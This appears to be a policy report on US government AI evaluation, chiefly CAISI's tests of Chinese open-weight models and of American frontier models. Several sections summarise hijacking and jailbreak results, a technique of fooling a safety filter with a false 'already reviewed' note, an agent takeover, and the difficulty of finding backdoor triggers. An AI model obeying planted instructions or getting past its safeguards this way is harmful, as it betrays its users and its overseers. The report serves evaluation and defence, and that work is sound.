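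Uplift trials are slow and expensive, and a newer model may be released before the results arrive. For dangerous subjects, researchers also have to use a harmless substitute, such as growing a safe microbe in place of a deadly one, and argue that the skills carry over. Benchmarks are much faster, so a sensible agency would use them to narrow the options and keep uplift trials for decisions where the human user matters most.

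### The consortium and the meetings

The Biden administration announced the NIST AI Consortium in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute Consortium. It grew to more than 280 organizations. On May 29, 2026, ten months after the White House included it in the plan, NIST renamed it, widened its scope and invited new members.

The consortium now has six task groups, which cover draft standards for AI testing, tools for assessing risks, gaps in evaluation methods, weaknesses of language models used for intelligence analysis, templates for documenting AI systems, and chemical and biological security. The last revives a group from the old consortium, so the renamed consortium still covers dangerous capabilities. In late July, NIST's *AI Consortium FAQs* said that activities would "resume in earnest" in August.

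FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members* reported in May that NIST had not made public any records of the consortium's meetings, goals or accomplishments, so outsiders have had little to judge it by. The new membership agreement may not help, because it limits members to one approved statement about the consortium, although they can repost NIST's announcements and submit opinion articles to NIST for clearance. NIST has a good reason to stop companies from using membership as an endorsement of their products, but the rule is broad enough to discourage members from publicly criticizing a proposed test, and such criticism improves measurement methods.

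In its March presentation, NIST listed a series of public webinars under the directive on twice-yearly meetings of agencies and researchers. More than 1,700 people registered for the March webinar, on international AI standards, and over 1,000 for the April one, on building measurement into systems of AI agents. However, the Information Technology Laboratory runs the series, and only the April topic was clearly about evaluation. A webinar for a thousand people is also a poor place for an agency to explain why its own test failed. CAISI chairs a task force on national security testing in which several agencies compare their work, but its members are all government bodies.

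### Testbeds

A testbed lets people try an AI system in realistic conditions. For a crop-spraying robot, this might be a working farm with mud, dust and a bad wireless connection. The White House asked NSF and the Energy Department to invest in secure testbeds in sectors such as agriculture, transportation and health care. Part of the aim was for researchers to use the testbeds to develop prototypes and bring them to market.

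NSF promised AI testbeds on the day the plan came out, MeriTalk reported. By August 2026 it had funded "AI-ready testbeds" for agriculture, transportation, disaster response, wireless systems and other fields, according to a Wilson Center audit, which gave no total for them. The audit also lists $400 million that NSF announced for automated laboratories, a separate recommendation in the plan. Of that, $380 million is NSF's own money and at least $20 million is from philanthropists. The $400 million is four times the maximum in NSF's earlier call for proposals.

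The Energy Department's contribution is harder to identify. Its Argonne National Laboratory has an AI Testbed that predates the plan, but researchers use it to try out unusual AI chips, not to run the kind of real-world trials the White House described.

Testbeds need long-term funding because rare failures take many trials to find. A robot that fails in 1% of its runs has about a 5% chance of completing 300 runs without a failure (0.99^300). After 300 failure-free runs, its owner can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1%. Showing with the same confidence that the rate is below 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 failure-free runs. If engineers change the software in the meantime, some of the earlier evidence no longer applies.

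Raj Korpan doubted that NSF could do its share, arguing in Brookings' *What to make of the Trump administration's AI Action Plan* that the administration was gutting the agency it relied on for testbeds and much else. AIP reported that the president's budget request would have increased AI funding in many of NSF's research directorates while cutting those directorates' overall budgets by 40% to 75%. Congress rejected most of the cuts for 2026, and NSF funded both the testbeds and the laboratory network, so Korpan's fear has not come true for those projects. The 2027 budget is still unsettled, however, and a testbed that loses its operating staff after two years is of little use for finding rare failures.

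### Whether agencies use the tests when they buy AI

CAISI's partnership with the General Services Administration (GSA), announced in March 2026, is the most direct attempt to connect CAISI's methods with purchasing. GSA runs USAi, a platform through which federal employees can use AI models. CAISI is to help GSA choose and interpret benchmarks and test models in real government work. GSA also promised guidelines and checklists for other agencies. These would come closer to what the White House asked for than AI 800-2 does, because they would be written for federal buyers.

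If GSA tests a model once, twenty agencies can avoid paying for the same basic test and spend their money on checking how the model handles their own documents. Edward Forst, the head of GSA, said the partnership gives agencies "the tools they need to adopt AI with confidence". Craig Burkhardt, then acting director of NIST, said it would enable agencies to adopt AI in ways that help the American people.

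The Wilson Center was less convinced in August. It found that CAISI had a working evaluation program, but the public record did not yet show how agencies used the findings in procurement or other decisions. It suggested that confusion in the AI industry about what benchmarks are good for could explain the gap. It also cited the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits agencies for Congress and found that four of them, including GSA, were not systematically collecting lessons from their AI purchases.

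Forst and Burkhardt spoke five months before that audit and described what the partnership would do, so their statements do not rebut the audit's findings. The lack of a public record is fairly weak evidence on its own, because agencies normally keep their comparisons of competing bids confidential. GAO's finding is more worrying because its auditors have access to agencies' internal records. If an agency does not record how its last AI system performed, it cannot check whether the test it used to choose that system predicted its performance.

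## CAISI's evaluations of Chinese models

Chinese developers release many of their best models with open weights, so anyone, including agencies and companies, can download, run and modify them. From September 2025 to September 2026, CAISI published six evaluations of open-weight models from DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Z.ai.

Two directives in the plan call for this work. The first directs CAISI to assess the security flaws, including possible backdoors, and "malign foreign influence" that could come with using adversaries' AI in critical infrastructure and elsewhere in the economy. It also directs CAISI to compare American and adversary systems and track how widely people use foreign ones. The second is the directive on censorship and Chinese Communist Party (CCP) talking points.

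### The first DeepSeek report

CAISI published its first evaluation on September 30, 2025, ten weeks after the plan came out. According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, CAISI compared three DeepSeek models (R1, R1-0528 and V3.1) with OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and gpt-oss and Anthropic's Opus 4. It used 19 benchmarks, 13 of them to measure performance. Some were public, and others were private benchmarks that CAISI had built with universities and federal agencies.

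CAISI ran DeepSeek's models from downloaded weights, not through the company's service, as Ticong (2025) reported in *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*. This is a sensible way to study a model, but it means the findings do not cover how DeepSeek handles its app users' data.

NIST's later *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking* lists scores on eight of the benchmarks, as percentages of tasks solved, for most of these models and for the next Chinese model that CAISI tested.

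| Benchmark | GPT-5 | Opus 4 | gpt-oss | DeepSeek V3.1 | Kimi K2 Thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-Bench (cyber) | 65.6 | 66.7 | 42.2 | 36.7 | 50.5 |
| Cybench (cyber) | 73.5 | 46.9 | 49.5 | 40.0 | 40.0 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software repair) | 63.0 | 66.7 | 42.6 | 54.8 | 56.2 |
| MMLU-Pro (academic knowledge) | 89.8 | 90.2 | 85.5 | 89.0 | 89.3 |
| MMMLU (knowledge in many languages) | 87.7 | 83.8 | 77.7 | 82.2 | 83.2 |
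| GPQA (graduate science) | 86.9 | 78.8 | 71.2 | 79.3 | 83.8 |
| SMT 2025 (mathematics) | 91.8 | 82.2 | 82.3 | 86.2 | 93.1 |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 91.9 | 66.7 | 72.9 | 77.6 | 84.3 |

Commerce Secretary Lutnick said the evaluation made it clear that "American AI dominates, with DeepSeek trailing far behind." The scores support this for cyber tasks, where the best American model solved 30 percentage points more of the tasks than V3.1, DeepSeek's best model. On academic knowledge, the difference was about one point. V3.1 also beat gpt-oss, the only American model in the group with open weights, on six of the eight benchmarks. Based on these scores alone, a company that wanted to run a model on its own machines could reasonably have preferred DeepSeek's.

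CAISI found that one American model cost 35% less on average than a DeepSeek model with similar performance, even though DeepSeek was known for low prices. Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025) identified the American model as GPT-5 mini. According to i-HLS, an Israeli security news site, CAISI matched the two models by performance, not size. Daily Security Review's *NIST Flags DeepSeek Adoption Over Security, Censorship and Cost Concerns* noted that CAISI acknowledged limits to the comparison.

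In CAISI's hijacking tests, agents built on R1-0528, DeepSeek's most secure model, were on average 12 times more likely than agents built on American frontier models to obey an attacker's hidden instructions. Hijacked agents in the simulation sent phishing emails, ran malware and gave away login details. When the testers used a common jailbreak, a prompt designed to get around a model's refusals, R1-0528 complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

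i-HLS reported that CAISI asked 190 questions about Chinese history and politics, in English and Chinese. DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate and misleading CCP narratives as the American models did.

NIST's announcement gives the hijacking and political results only as ratios, which are hard to act on without the baseline rates. A twelvefold difference could mean 12% instead of 1%, or 60% instead of 5%, and a buyer would react very differently to the two.

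CAISI also found that downloads of DeepSeek's models had grown nearly 1,000% since January 2025. Downloads are only a rough measure of use, because a cloud company can download a model once and serve it to a million people, and an automated script can download the same model every night.

### Kimi K2 Thinking

In December 2025, CAISI published a much shorter evaluation of Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking. CAISI judged the model the most capable from China at the time of its release, but only modestly better than DeepSeek V3.1. The scores in the table mostly support this, although Kimi K2 Thinking scored almost 14 points higher than V3.1 on CVE-Bench. It beat GPT-5 on one mathematics test but was behind Opus 4, which was almost six months older, on cyber and software tasks.

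The political results are more informative than the first report's because CAISI gave absolute numbers for each language. In Chinese, the model's answers agreed with about 26% of the CCP talking points in the test, about the same share as for R1-0528, the most censored Chinese model CAISI had tested. In English they agreed with 7%, and in Spanish and Arabic the model was barely censored. CAISI had added questions since the first report, so the two sets of scores are not comparable.

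The difference between languages has at least two possible causes. China requires public AI services to uphold "core socialist values", so developers have a legal reason to train their models to avoid certain answers. The difference could also come from training data, because much of the Chinese text that any model learns from has already been censored. CAISI asked GPT-5 the same questions in the same four languages. This is a good way to separate the two causes, because an American model would be affected by the censored text but not by the Chinese legal requirement. For an American company whose customers write in English, the 7% figure is more useful.

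Few people were using the model. A month after its release, it had a tenth as many downloads from the model-sharing site Hugging Face as DeepSeek R1 had at the same point, and less than a twentieth as many as gpt-oss.

### DeepSeek V4 Pro and the eight-month gap

In May 2026, CAISI expressed the gap between American and Chinese models in months for the first time. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* placed the model about eight months behind the American frontier, while DeepSeek's own results suggested a gap of about two months.

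CAISI uses item response theory, a method from school testing. Like the mixed models that NIST tried in its statistics report, it estimates the abilities of AI models and the difficulties of tasks together. It assumes that a model with ability θ solves a task of difficulty δ with probability σ(θ − δ), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^−x), so a model has a 50% chance when its ability equals the task's difficulty. CAISI converts the abilities to a scale on which each additional 400 points multiplies the odds of success by ten.

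On that scale, V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, the strongest American model in the comparison, scored 1,260. The 460-point difference means that GPT-5.5's odds of succeeding on a task are about 14 times V4 Pro's (10^(460/400)), so if V4 Pro has an even chance, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93% of the time (14/15). CAISI estimated the delay by looking for the date when the best American models were at V4 Pro's level. It found that V4 Pro performed about as well as GPT-5, which had come out eight months earlier.

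The calculation assumes that a single number can describe a model's ability, which fits V4 Pro badly. V4 Pro scored slightly higher than Anthropic's Opus 4.6 on all three mathematics benchmarks but 17 points lower on ARC-AGI-2, which tests abstract reasoning with visual puzzles. CAISI weighted five domains equally, so abstract reasoning counted for a fifth of the result, although ARC-AGI-2 was the only benchmark listed for it. Different weights would have produced a different number of months.

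DeepSeek had chosen its own benchmarks, and developers tend to choose ones that make their models look good. CAISI said it had committed to its list before seeing the results. It also used two tests whose questions were not public, so the answers were unlikely to have been in V4 Pro's training data. These are strong reasons to trust CAISI's estimate of eight months more than DeepSeek's estimate of two, but the true figure still depends on the task.

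CAISI reversed its earlier finding on cost. V4 Pro was cheaper than GPT-5.4 mini, the closest American match, on five of seven benchmarks, and ranged from 53% cheaper to 41% more expensive. Which model is cheaper can depend on the task, because DeepSeek charged more than OpenAI for new input but less for stored input and output. Per million tokens (pieces of words), DeepSeek charged $1.74 for new input, $0.0145 for input it had already stored, and $3.48 for output, while OpenAI charged $0.75, $0.075 and $4.50. A task with 100,000 tokens of new input and 20,000 of output would cost about 24 cents with DeepSeek and 17 cents with OpenAI. A long agent task that rereads a million stored tokens and writes 20,000 would cost about 8 cents with DeepSeek and 17 cents with OpenAI.

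The reversal is also mild evidence that CAISI reports results that do not suit the administration. Lutnick presented the first report as proof of American dominance, and seven months later his department published a cost comparison that mostly favored DeepSeek.

### GLM-5.2

CAISI's most detailed report of 2026 concerns GLM-5.2, which the Beijing company Z.ai released on June 16. CAISI finished the assessment on July 8 and, according to NIST, published it on July 17. NIST's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) describes the model as probably the most capable open-weight model at its release, similar to GPT-5.2 from December 2025. In cyber capability, CAISI rated it level with Opus 4.6 from February 2026.

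CAISI downloaded GLM-5.2's weights and ran them on rented cloud servers, using Z.ai's recommended settings and the same compressed version that Z.ai seems to offer its customers. To check for mistakes in the setup, it first reproduced two of Z.ai's published results. It accessed the OpenAI and Anthropic models through cloud services. CAISI set fixed limits on how much computing all the models could use, such as 300 messages per task on ExploitBench.

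| Benchmark | GLM-5.2 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench (cyber) | 21.4 | Not tested | 38.1 | 40.7 | 57.2 |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (cyber) | 39.3 | 32 (estimated) | 48.4 | 70.5 | 65.6 |
| PortBench (software) | 41.7 | 43.8 | 60.7 | 78.0 | 80.1 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software) | 75.3 | 73.6 | 87.1 | 81.0 | 89.6 |
| FrontierScience | 74.5 | 73.5 | 79.5 | 79.0 | 83.0 |
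| GPQA Diamond (science) | 91.4 | 90.4 | 90.9 | 95.5 | 92.9 |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 98.6 | 97.1 | 97.1 | 100.0 | 99.5 |
| PUMaC 2024 (mathematics) | 95.5 | 96.4 | 97.3 | 96.4 | 97.7 |
| SMT 2025 (mathematics) | 97.8 | 95.7 | 95.7 | 98.7 | 95.0 |

ExploitBench measures how far a model gets in turning 41 known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine into working attacks. CTF-Archive-Diamond contains 285 difficult security puzzles. PortBench has a model rewrite a program in another programming language and uses hidden tests to check whether the new version works. The mathematics benchmarks are no longer much use for measuring the gap, because every model gets nearly everything right.

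GLM-5.2 resisted hijacking surprisingly well. CAISI tried 31 publicly known attacks against each model, covering four attacker goals and three places to hide instructions (emails, calendar entries and documents), and none worked on GLM-5.2. In a second test, an automated system that invents new attacks needed more tries to hijack GLM-5.2 than to hijack other open-weight models, but fewer than to hijack the closed American ones. The second test is weaker evidence because it covered only one goal and one hiding place.

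GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 openly malicious cyber requests, even when CAISI used the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks. But it refused none of ten ExploitBench tasks that involved building attacks without a stated malicious purpose. It also answered sensitive biology questions more often and in more detail than the American models, though less often than other Chinese models.

The report covers the competition between the countries, including Z.ai's finances. The company's revenue was $105 million in 2025, and its market value had risen from $7 billion in January to about $65 billion. The report includes no monetary cost comparison and no questions about politics.

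### Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3

CAISI's next two publications covered only cyber capabilities. Both came out after it reportedly stopped publishing in June 2026, so the halt did not extend to Chinese models.

Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 on July 16, first as a service. A week later CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute published joint results in NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*. They had to limit the tests because of how Moonshot hosted the model. Kimi K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2. It never reached full control of the target in the 41 tasks, whereas the strongest models did so in 20 on average. (The 24% for GLM-5.2 is higher than the 21.4% CAISI had published six days earlier, and the joint assessment does not account for the difference.)

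The institutes also had Kimi K3 attempt a 32-step attack on a simulated company network. A human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. It completed the attack in one of ten attempts, while the two most reliable models did so in six and seven. The network had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so a real company with a competent security team would be harder to attack.

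Z.ai launched GLM-5.3 on August 14 but delayed releasing the weights by two weeks to strengthen its safety controls, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). CAISI published its assessment on September 17 and called GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model, according to *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, an Anthropic post by Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026). In its own tests, Anthropic got past the model's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time with simple techniques. Anthropic competes with Z.ai and sells closed models, so it has an interest in this conclusion.

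Two other testers also found that GLM-5.3 had strong cyber capabilities. The security company Irregular found that the model completed 3 of 13 complex attack scenarios at least once, the best result it had recorded for an openly available model, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). Japan's AI Safety Institute found that the model was more than twice as capable as its predecessor at developing attack code, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026).

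Z.ai's own scores for GLM-5.3 are not directly comparable with CAISI's earlier results. On its model page, *GLM-5.3*, Z.ai says it ran each ExploitBench task three times and credited the model with every milestone it reached in any run.

As of early December, NIST's publication list included no later evaluation of a Chinese model. The list may be incomplete because it omits the evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking.

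### Is the gap closing?

CAISI has not published a gap in months for every model. For two of the rows below, the gap is calculated from the release dates of the American models that CAISI named as equivalents. For Kimi K2 Thinking, the dates give only a minimum gap.

| Chinese model | American comparison | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 Thinking (November 2025) | Below Opus 4 (May 2025) on cyber and software tasks | More than 5 months |
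| DeepSeek V4 Pro (April 2026) | Similar to GPT-5 (August 2025) | About 8 months |
| GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | Similar to GPT-5.2 (December 2025) | About 6 months |
| GLM-5.2, cyber only | Similar to Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | About 4 months |

The drop from eight months to six is weak evidence of Chinese progress. GLM-5.2 beat V4 Pro by seven points on the security puzzles, but V4 Pro's score there is partly an estimate. On the other seven benchmarks CAISI ran on both models, their scores were within about two points of each other. CAISI also changed the tests between the reports. It added ExploitBench, which it had not run on V4 Pro, and the benchmarks it describes for GLM-5.2 no longer include ARC-AGI-2, on which V4 Pro had done badly. Part of the two-month improvement may therefore come from the change of tests.

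The evidence on cyber capabilities is better. GLM-5.2, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 came out within about two months of each other, and each was stronger than the one before. This shows that Chinese open-weight models were improving rapidly, though American models were improving too. UK AISI has measured the gap separately with its own tasks, so its results do not depend on CAISI's choice of benchmarks or its statistical model.

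A gap measured in months can also mislead when progress speeds up. A six-month gap is 300 points if the American frontier gains 50 points a month, but 600 points if it gains 100. An official who wants to know whether a Chinese model can break into a hospital network should look at its results on that kind of task rather than at how far it trails the leading American model.

### Models with and without extra safeguards

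American companies add protections to their models, such as separate programs that block dangerous requests and answers. An open-weight model has none of these unless the person running it adds them. In its evaluation of GLM-5.2, CAISI tested hijacking and malicious requests with the American protections switched on and added none to the Chinese models, so the results reflect those protections as well as the models themselves.

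An outside filter could make a large difference. Suppose an American model alone would comply with 40% of malicious requests, and a filter stops 80% of those. Testers would measure 8% compliance. If an unfiltered Chinese model complies with 94%, the measured gap is 86 points. If the same filter also stopped 80% of the requests the Chinese model complies with, its measured rate would fall to about 19% and the gap to 11 points, without any change to either model.

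CAISI tested the models this way to match what users would actually get. That is a fair test for a small company that downloads a model and uses it as is, but less so for a bank that would add its own filters. It also cannot show which developer trained its model more carefully. CAISI could find this out by also testing the American models with their external protections off, as it already does when measuring capability.

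The comparison matters less for deliberate misuse, because anyone who has the weights can remove the model's safeguards. CAISI said so in the GLM-5.2 report and called its results a lower bound on how easily someone could misuse the model. An attacker can use all of GLM-5.2's capabilities, but only those of Opus 4.8 that Anthropic's filters allow. CAISI's comparison of raw capability therefore understates how useful the Chinese model is to criminals relative to the American one.

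### Weak security and bad intentions

Lutnick concluded from the first report that "relying on foreign AI is dangerous and shortsighted." The hijacking results show that it was risky to give an agent based on DeepSeek's models access to passwords, but they don't show that DeepSeek intended this. A model can be easy to hijack because its developer spent too little on security or because its developer deliberately left a weakness. Neglect is the simpler explanation, since security training costs money and DeepSeek was competing mainly on capability and price.

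GLM-5.2, made by a Beijing company, resisted all 31 public attacks, which is further evidence against treating the weakness as a feature of Chinese AI. A buyer would do better to check the individual model than to rely on its developer's nationality.

Unlike general weakness, a deliberate backdoor would probably not show up in ordinary tests, because they would not trigger it. CAISI has not announced finding a backdoor in any Chinese model. The GLM-5.2 report does not describe a test for one, even though the plan mentions backdoors and NIST still lists them in the center's mission.

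Such a test would be difficult because the tester would have to find the secret trigger. If the trigger were a random string of eight lowercase letters, there would be about 209 billion possibilities (26^8), and trying them all at 1,000 a second would take more than six years. Looking inside the model may be quicker, and open weights make that possible, but no one has a method that reliably finds every backdoor. CAISI may also have looked for backdoors and kept the results secret. The public record therefore doesn't show whether these models contain backdoors.

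Suspicious behavior in a model can be hard to interpret. In November 2025, the security company CrowdStrike reported that DeepSeek-R1 wrote insecure code more often when the prompt mentioned subjects that are politically sensitive in China, such as Tibet. CrowdStrike thought this was more likely an accidental side effect of training the model to follow the Chinese government's line than a deliberately planted trigger. The code is equally insecure either way, but an accident would give no reason to expect other hidden triggers.

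The political results are better evidence of intent than the security results, because Chinese law requires developers to aim for certain political content. But how much the models influence Americans depends on what Americans ask them. A model that gives the CCP's account of Tiananmen Square may still be good at tasks unrelated to politics, such as sorting invoices.

### What outsiders cannot check

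CAISI keeps several of its tests private, including PortBench, the hijacking tests and the questions about cyberattacks and biology. It has good reasons, since developers could train on published questions, and a list of effective biology questions could help people who want to cause harm. But outsiders cannot find mistakes in the grading, judge whether the tasks are representative or repeat the tests with different settings. With only 30 malicious cyber requests, one wrongly graded answer changes a model's score by more than three percentage points.

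CAISI used PortBench to challenge the developers' claims. Z.ai placed GLM-5.2 between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 on coding, but CAISI said GLM-5.2 did much worse than even Opus 4.6 on an "uncontaminated" software test, meaning one whose questions had not leaked.

The scores in the V4 Pro evaluation don't suggest that Chinese developers trained on the public tests. V4 Pro scored 74% on the public SWE-Bench Verified and 44% on PortBench, a drop of 30 points. GPT-5.4 mini, an American model of similar overall ability, dropped 32 points, from 73% to 41%. The likelier explanation is that PortBench is harder and separates strong models from middling ones. It is still a useful test, and CAISI promised in May to publish a detailed description of it.

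CAISI could let outsiders check more of its work without giving away the test questions. It could publish a few sample tasks, release old tests once it has replaced them, or ask another institute to grade a sample of the answers. The joint work on Kimi K3 partly achieved this, since two governments put their names to the results and the main cyber benchmark was public.

### Who used the findings

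The Wilson Center found that the public record does not show how agencies use CAISI's evaluations in purchasing. How agencies use them for critical infrastructure is also unclear. Some decisions about Chinese AI came before the evaluations. In March 2025, six months before CAISI's first report, bureaus of the Commerce Department itself told staff not to use DeepSeek on government devices. Those bans were mainly about data going to China, which CAISI's tests, run on its own servers, did not examine.

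Companies have more to gain from the reports, because they can legally use these models and many do. A company can learn from the GLM-5.2 report that the model resists known hijacking attacks fairly well but needs outside filters if strangers can send it requests. It can also learn that the results may not apply to Z.ai's own online service, which CAISI did not test.

The plan also called for an assessment of the risks of Chinese AI in American critical infrastructure. To do this, CAISI would have to find out which utilities, hospitals and pipeline operators use the models, and for what. The adoption figures it has announced are download counts, which do not show whether the user is a power company or a hobbyist.

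## Government testing of American frontier models

CAISI can download a Chinese open-weight model as soon as its developer releases it. But it needs permission to test the leading American models before release, because the companies keep the weights private and no law requires them to submit a model. The White House accepted this limit in the plan and directed CAISI to evaluate frontier systems for national security risks in partnership with their developers.

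The testing grew under voluntary agreements until the spring of 2026, when an Anthropic model with unusual hacking ability changed the administration's attitude. The president then gave the final say on which models need special treatment to the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which spies on foreign communications and protects classified networks.

### The agreements with developers

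Anthropic and OpenAI signed the first agreements in August 2024, when CAISI was still the AI Safety Institute, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*. Google, Microsoft, and xAI joined on May 5, 2026. CAISI had renegotiated the older agreements to reflect the plan and Commerce Secretary Lutnick's instructions, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Meta was the most prominent holdout. Hale (2026) reported in *'We hope to sign the agreement soon'* that the White House was still urging Meta to join on June 24.

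The agreements let the government test a model before and after its public release and do joint research with the developer. They also allow tests in classified facilities. By May, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. NIST described the agreements only in outline and did not say how long CAISI gets with a model, or what happens if the testers and the company disagree about the results.

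### How a test runs

A test begins when the developer gives CAISI early access. NIST says developers often provide a version with reduced or no safeguards, which lets testers distinguish the model's capabilities from the effects of its safeguards. For example, a model might answer 70 of 100 hard questions about dangerous viruses without safeguards and only 2 with them. If a jailbreak raises the figure to 50, the safeguards offer little protection against a determined user. Testers who had only the finished product and didn't know the jailbreak would have reported that the model answered 2 questions.

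Specialists then test the model in their own fields. In cybersecurity, they can give it known software flaws to exploit or a simulated company network to attack, as CAISI did with the Chinese models. In biology and chemistry, they can test whether the model can work out why a laboratory procedure failed, since a novice with a published recipe is likely to get stuck there. Experts have to grade many of these answers by hand, and some are too sensitive to leave a classified facility. Evaluators from other agencies can take part, and they give regular feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, the interagency group that CAISI chairs.

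CAISI reports its findings to the company privately. The company can then fix a weakness and send the model back for another test, but it decides for itself whether and when to release the model.

### What the companies have reported

In September 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic described what government testers had found. CyberScoop's *Top AI companies have spent months working with US, UK governments* summarized the results as a range of previously undiscovered vulnerabilities and attack techniques.

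OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) gives the most concrete example, the testing of ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user. CAISI had early access to learn how the system worked, and then attacked the released version. Its testers found two new security flaws and combined them with a hijacking attack. In about half of their attempts, they could take over the computer the agent was using and impersonate the user on websites where the user had logged in. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day. Anthropic reported that government testers had fooled an early version of its safety filters by adding a false note that a person had already reviewed the request.

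These findings are useful because each company's own security team had missed them. But the companies chose what to publish, and a flaw that took a day to fix reflects well on them. Their accounts contain much more about weaknesses in safeguards than about how much the unprotected models could help someone build a weapon.

The center used to publish some results itself. In December 2024, it and its British counterpart released a pre-deployment evaluation of OpenAI's o1, which solved 18 of 40 cybersecurity challenges, while the best earlier model in the comparison solved 14. Most of the 40-odd evaluations since 2024 have stayed private.

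### Mythos and the White House

In the spring of 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude Mythos Preview could exploit vulnerabilities in major operating systems and applications without human help. It withheld the model from the public but gave about 50 organizations access through a program called Project Glasswing so that they could find and fix flaws in their own software. According to *US to Evaluate Upcoming Models*, the White House opposed Anthropic's plan to add another 70 organizations, citing national security and doubts that Anthropic had enough computing power to serve both its existing users and the government.

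The White House also began to consider a larger role for itself. In late April, the Office of the National Cyber Director met twice with companies and trade groups about models like Mythos. Axios' *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models* (2026) reported that the office was discussing a framework in which the Pentagon would lead safety tests of AI that federal, state and local governments use. A day after that report, CAISI announced its three new agreements. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) called this a sharp change for an administration that had put rapid innovation first.

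The White House had already given a reason for this change of emphasis in the July 2025 plan, which warned that frontier models might soon help people carry out cyberattacks. Mythos Preview suggested that this had happened.

### Executive Order 14409

Trump signed the order on June 2. Unlike the plan, it binds agencies and sets deadlines. The White House gave the Treasury, the NSA and CISA 60 days to create a classified benchmark of AI models' cyber capabilities and to choose the score at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The NSA director decides whether a model qualifies after consulting the national cyber director, the president's science adviser, the director of CISA and, where appropriate, other defense officials.

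The order does not mention CAISI, which the plan put in charge of frontier testing. The Commerce Department has a consulting role through the director of NIST, so CAISI has no formal part in deciding which models are covered. CAISI's agreements with developers remain in place.

The same agencies also had to design a voluntary framework. Under it, a developer can ask the government whether a model is covered, give the government access for up to 30 days, and work with it to choose "trusted partners" who get the model early. Early access is meant to let defenders, such as banks and electric utilities, use the model to find and repair flaws in their own systems before criminals have anything comparable.

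The order places the 30 days before a model's release to other trusted partners, which may itself come weeks before the public release, though news reports often described the period as a review before public release. A developer that finished a model on September 1 could give the government until October 1, give the partners until November 1, and then release the model publicly. The government's part could be much shorter, since 30 days is a maximum. An earlier draft had 90 days, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*.

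The designation covers only cyber capabilities, so the order carries out only part of the plan's directive. A model that could help someone design a virus but was mediocre at hacking would not qualify. Chemical and biological testing still depends on CAISI's agreements and on any testing the companies and other agencies do.

### How voluntary is it?

The order says that nothing in its section on frontier models authorizes a mandatory license or permit for releasing an AI model, so a developer can refuse access. Christopher Koopman, who heads the Abundance Institute, a group that favors light regulation of new technology, noted in an article by Breaking Defense (2026) that the developer still cannot refuse the designation. The NSA can apply it using a benchmark that the developer cannot see or contest, and the developer decides whether to grant access only afterward.

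Koopman's objection matters even though the label has no direct legal penalty, because the government has other powers. The order rules out a new licensing power under that section, but another section preserves agencies' existing legal authority. Ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department used that kind of authority against Anthropic.

The NSA's position is also unusual because its director helps set the standard and then decides which models meet it. Suppose the benchmark had 50 tasks and the threshold was 60%. A model that would solve 60% of such tasks in the long run could score anywhere from about 46% to 74% on the test, because the margin of error with so few tasks is nearly 14 percentage points. Whether the NSA designated that model would depend largely on which tasks it had picked. The developer could point this out if the benchmark were public, but with a classified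 benchmark it may not learn its model's score, because the agencies share their assessments with developers "as appropriate".

### The halt on publication

On June 9, the *Wall Street Journal*, citing unnamed sources, reported that administration officials had told CAISI to stop publishing its model assessments while agencies put the order into effect. As Gizmodo recounted, the officials included Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, and they acted because they worried that models such as Mythos could help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. CAISI was to continue its tests and share the results inside the government. Some officials thought the order had given a new group work that CAISI was already doing.

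CAISI's later reports on GLM-5.2, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 show that the halt was narrower than it sounds. The GLM-5.2 report even gave scores for American models, including Mythos Preview.

Most likely, the instruction applied to separate reports on American models, or officials made exceptions for reports on Chinese ones. Either way, the public can see how an American model performs when CAISI compares it with a Chinese one, but gets no account of the American model's safeguards or biological risks. The halt also outlasted its reported purpose. The agencies finished the framework by the start of August, but in November ABC News still reported that CAISI had stopped publishing its research.

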